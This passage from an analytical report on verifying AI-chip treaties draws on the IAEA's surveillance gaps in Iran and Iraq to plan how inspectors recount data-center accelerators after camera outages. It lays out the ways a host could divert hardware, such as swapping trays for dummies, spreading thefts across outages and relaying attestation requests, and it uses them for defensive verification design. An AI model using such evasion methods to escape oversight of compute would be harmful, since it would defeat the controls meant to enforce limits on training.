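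Iran and the IAEA agreed on new cameras in December 2021, after the Karaj workshop had gone almost six months without working surveillance (IAEA, 2021). Murphy (2022), in *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says*, reports that Iran notified the agency on January 19, 2022, that it had moved production equipment to Isfahan. The agency installed cameras there five days later and sealed the machines that remained at Karaj.

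The next move, to Natanz, was a better example of switching from seals to cameras. According to Crisis Group, the agency finished installing its cameras on April 12 and only then removed the seals from the machines, which were due to start operating the next day. But on April 14, Iran's envoy said that the agency would not get the footage until Iran resumed full compliance with the JCPOA. Until then, the cameras could record production, but inspectors could not see the recordings.

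In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed under the JCPOA. The IAEA says it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

The agency could still inspect Iran's declared enrichment plants. Before June 2025, they contained 125 full-sized cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, totaling more than 20,000 machines. But the agency could not tell how many more centrifuges Iran had built and stored elsewhere. A data-center verifier would be in a similar position if it could inspect the racks but not the storeroom or the deliveries.

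The agency lost its remaining access after Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between June 13 and 24, 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. Satellite images showed that the attacks had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop, but such images cannot show where earlier production went. The agency also lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stocks of nuclear material.

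The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory. It also could not say whether Iran had stopped making centrifuges, because it had been unable to carry out verification at the workshops since February 2021. On visits in 2022, inspectors were allowed to install cameras but not to check what Iran had produced.

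The situation had not improved by November 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13, which said that inspectors had still not returned to any of the facilities bombed in 2025 and had never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared that year. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On November 19, four Western governments pressed Iran to readmit inspectors, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

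### Centrifuge parts and accelerators

Accelerators are more like centrifuge parts than nuclear fuel. Rotor tubes and accelerators are manufactured goods that fit in ordinary boxes, without the radiation or heavy casks that help inspectors follow spent fuel. Many look identical, and nothing about them reveals their location when switched off or in storage.

Centrifuge rotors, like accelerators, come in whole numbers, so the same inventory equation works for them, with the workshop's output in place of arrivals. When the cameras at Karaj disappeared, this output became unknown. Counting the centrifuges in the enrichment plants could not establish it, because Iran could have stored finished parts elsewhere.

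A gap in footage should be easier to repair at a data center than at Karaj. Data centers use accelerators but do not make them, so no more can disappear than were present when the cameras stopped. Accelerators also have individual keys for attestation, and their manufacturer may have sales records outside the host's control. The parts made at Karaj lacked these advantages. This is less reassuring if the host's own country makes accelerators and the factory's output is unverified. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips through the supply chain, which could help in that case.

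### What to do after a gap

The verifier should first stop all outgoing hardware shipments. This can be a small burden on the host, since at 45 shipments of failed accelerators a year, a three-day freeze would usually delay at most one. Inspectors also need to stay at the staff exits, because a single accelerator fits in a bag.

The next step is to determine how long the gap lasted. It begins with the last image that has a valid signature and a trusted time, even if the host reported the failure later. It ends when the cameras are working again and inspectors have confirmed that nobody has tampered with them.

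The verifier can then estimate how much hardware could have moved. Suppose all cameras at the example site fail for six hours, and ten crews work throughout, each replacing a tray with a dummy every 15 minutes. Each crew could replace 24 trays, for a total of 240 trays containing 960 accelerators. The assumed 15 minutes includes time to carry the tray away. Pulling it out might take only 30 seconds, so crews that hid the trays nearby could replace many more.

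Seals and exit records can narrow the estimate. At up to 76 kilograms each, 240 trays could weigh 18 tonnes. If the portals kept working and no freight left, the trays should still be in the building, and inspectors can search for them. If electronic seals show that staff opened only 100 of the 1,400 racks, inspectors can focus on the 1,800 trays in those racks. They should still test a few trays from the other racks, in case the fault that stopped the cameras also affected the seals.

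#### The recount

Empty slots are quick to find, so the recount is mainly a search for dummies. By the sampling formula from the first count, about 310 random tests give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 240 dummies. At 20 minutes per tray, five teams working eight hours a day would finish these tests in a little over two and a half days.

This sample is large enough only if the host replaced as many trays as it could. A careful host would replace fewer, and 310 tests could easily miss a few dozen dummies. The verifier should therefore make the sample large enough to detect the smallest loss that matters.

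The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a dummy. Its last column shows how long the stolen accelerators would take to reach the draft agreement's limit for a training run, assuming each is equivalent to one H100.

| Trays replaced | Tests across the whole site | Working days for five teams | Tests if only 100 racks were open | Days to a prohibited training run |
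|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | about 310 | 3 | about 21 | 12 |
| 98 | about 760 | 6 | about 53 | 30 |
| 25 | about 2,850 | 24 | about 200 | 117 |
| 5 | about 11,400 | 95 | about 810 | about 580 |

Smaller thefts are harder to find, but a prohibited run takes longer on fewer stolen accelerators. On these assumptions, inspectors can finish every recount in the table before the run ends. That margin disappears if the accelerators are several times faster than an H100, or if the host combines hardware from several sites. Working seals would save far more time than more inspectors would, because seals reduce the number of trays to search by more than 90%.

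Remote attestation could provide a faster initial check. The verifier could send a request to every accelerator as soon as the power returned, and inspectors could start with those that did not respond. On an ordinary day, 150 to 175 trays might be unavailable for innocent reasons, so the list should be manageable. Inspectors would still need to physically test a random sample of the accelerators that responded, because a dummy could relay the request to a genuine chip elsewhere.

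Once inspectors confirm one dummy, the recount has to find out how wrong the inventory is, and a small sample is no longer enough. Opening all 25,200 trays would take five teams about 42 weeks, so a verifier would need more teams and some way to restrict the site's activity in the meantime.

A host might also take a few trays during each of a series of short outages. The risk of detection grows with each recount, because dummies from earlier outages are still in place. Suppose the host replaces 25 trays with dummies in each of four outages, and inspectors test 310 randomly chosen trays after each one. They have a 27 percent chance of finding a dummy in the first recount, but a 95 percent chance of finding at least one over all four. The host could avoid this growing risk only by returning the genuine trays before each recount.

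#### Deciding whether the outage was innocent

Inspectors should examine the failed equipment before anyone repairs or discards it. They can compare the host's explanation with records from the power company, the seals and the cameras that kept working. A failed power supply should affect everything connected to it and nothing else. Inspectors should be more suspicious if the outage affected only the views of one workshop, or began just before an undeclared repair. At Karaj, the 73-day delay and the missing recording unit made such an examination much less useful.

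The verifier needs to recount the accelerators after an outage, whether or not the host caused it. Even if a fire, a storm or a foreign attack stopped the cameras, the host could have used the opportunity to move hardware. A recount that finds no discrepancy provides a new baseline inventory, though it cannot show that every accelerator was there throughout the gap. This matters little if the gap lasted six hours, but in six months the host could have used the hardware elsewhere and returned it.

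Some outages will remain unexplained. The verifier should then report that it cannot confirm compliance, which is weaker than accusing the host of cheating. The IAEA made this distinction in January 2026, when it warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to rule out diversion of nuclear material. The agreement still has to attach consequences to such a finding. Otherwise, a host that expected a recount to expose a violation could refuse entry to avoid the penalty for a confirmed one.

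### Undeclared sites

Even if every camera works, the verifier has no view of sites that the host never declared. The IAEA learned this in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center, while a secret weapons program used other buildings there and elsewhere. Accurate inspections of the declared material could therefore reveal nothing about the program.

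Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this failure partly to the agency's reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities. Baker notes that the safeguards system of that period focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In the cases Baker reviewed, every secret program ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because a secret AI project might need only weeks to complete a prohibited training run.

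After the Gulf War, the United Nations installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The cameras helped confirm that nothing prohibited was happening there, but the UN had to know about the test stands first. Similarly, cameras in a declared data center can help detect hardware leaving for a secret site, but they cannot detect a secret site whose accelerators came directly from a factory, from smugglers or from an undeclared stockpile.

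The IAEA responded to Iraq by looking at a state's nuclear activities as a whole. A supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol gives inspectors broader access to information and locations, and intelligence agencies can volunteer tips about suspicious sites. Baker found no known major failures of this stronger system, but it depends on access that a state can withdraw. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran resumes, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

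Scher and colleagues propose a similar mix of sources for AI chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine supply-chain records with whistleblower reports, electricity-use data and inspections of suspicious sites. Electricity data would be more useful for finding large sites than small ones. At 135 kilowatts per rack of 72 accelerators, 392 accelerators need about 735 kilowatts, no more than many factories use. The only warning of a site that small may be a missing delivery in the manufacturer's records or a tip from an employee.
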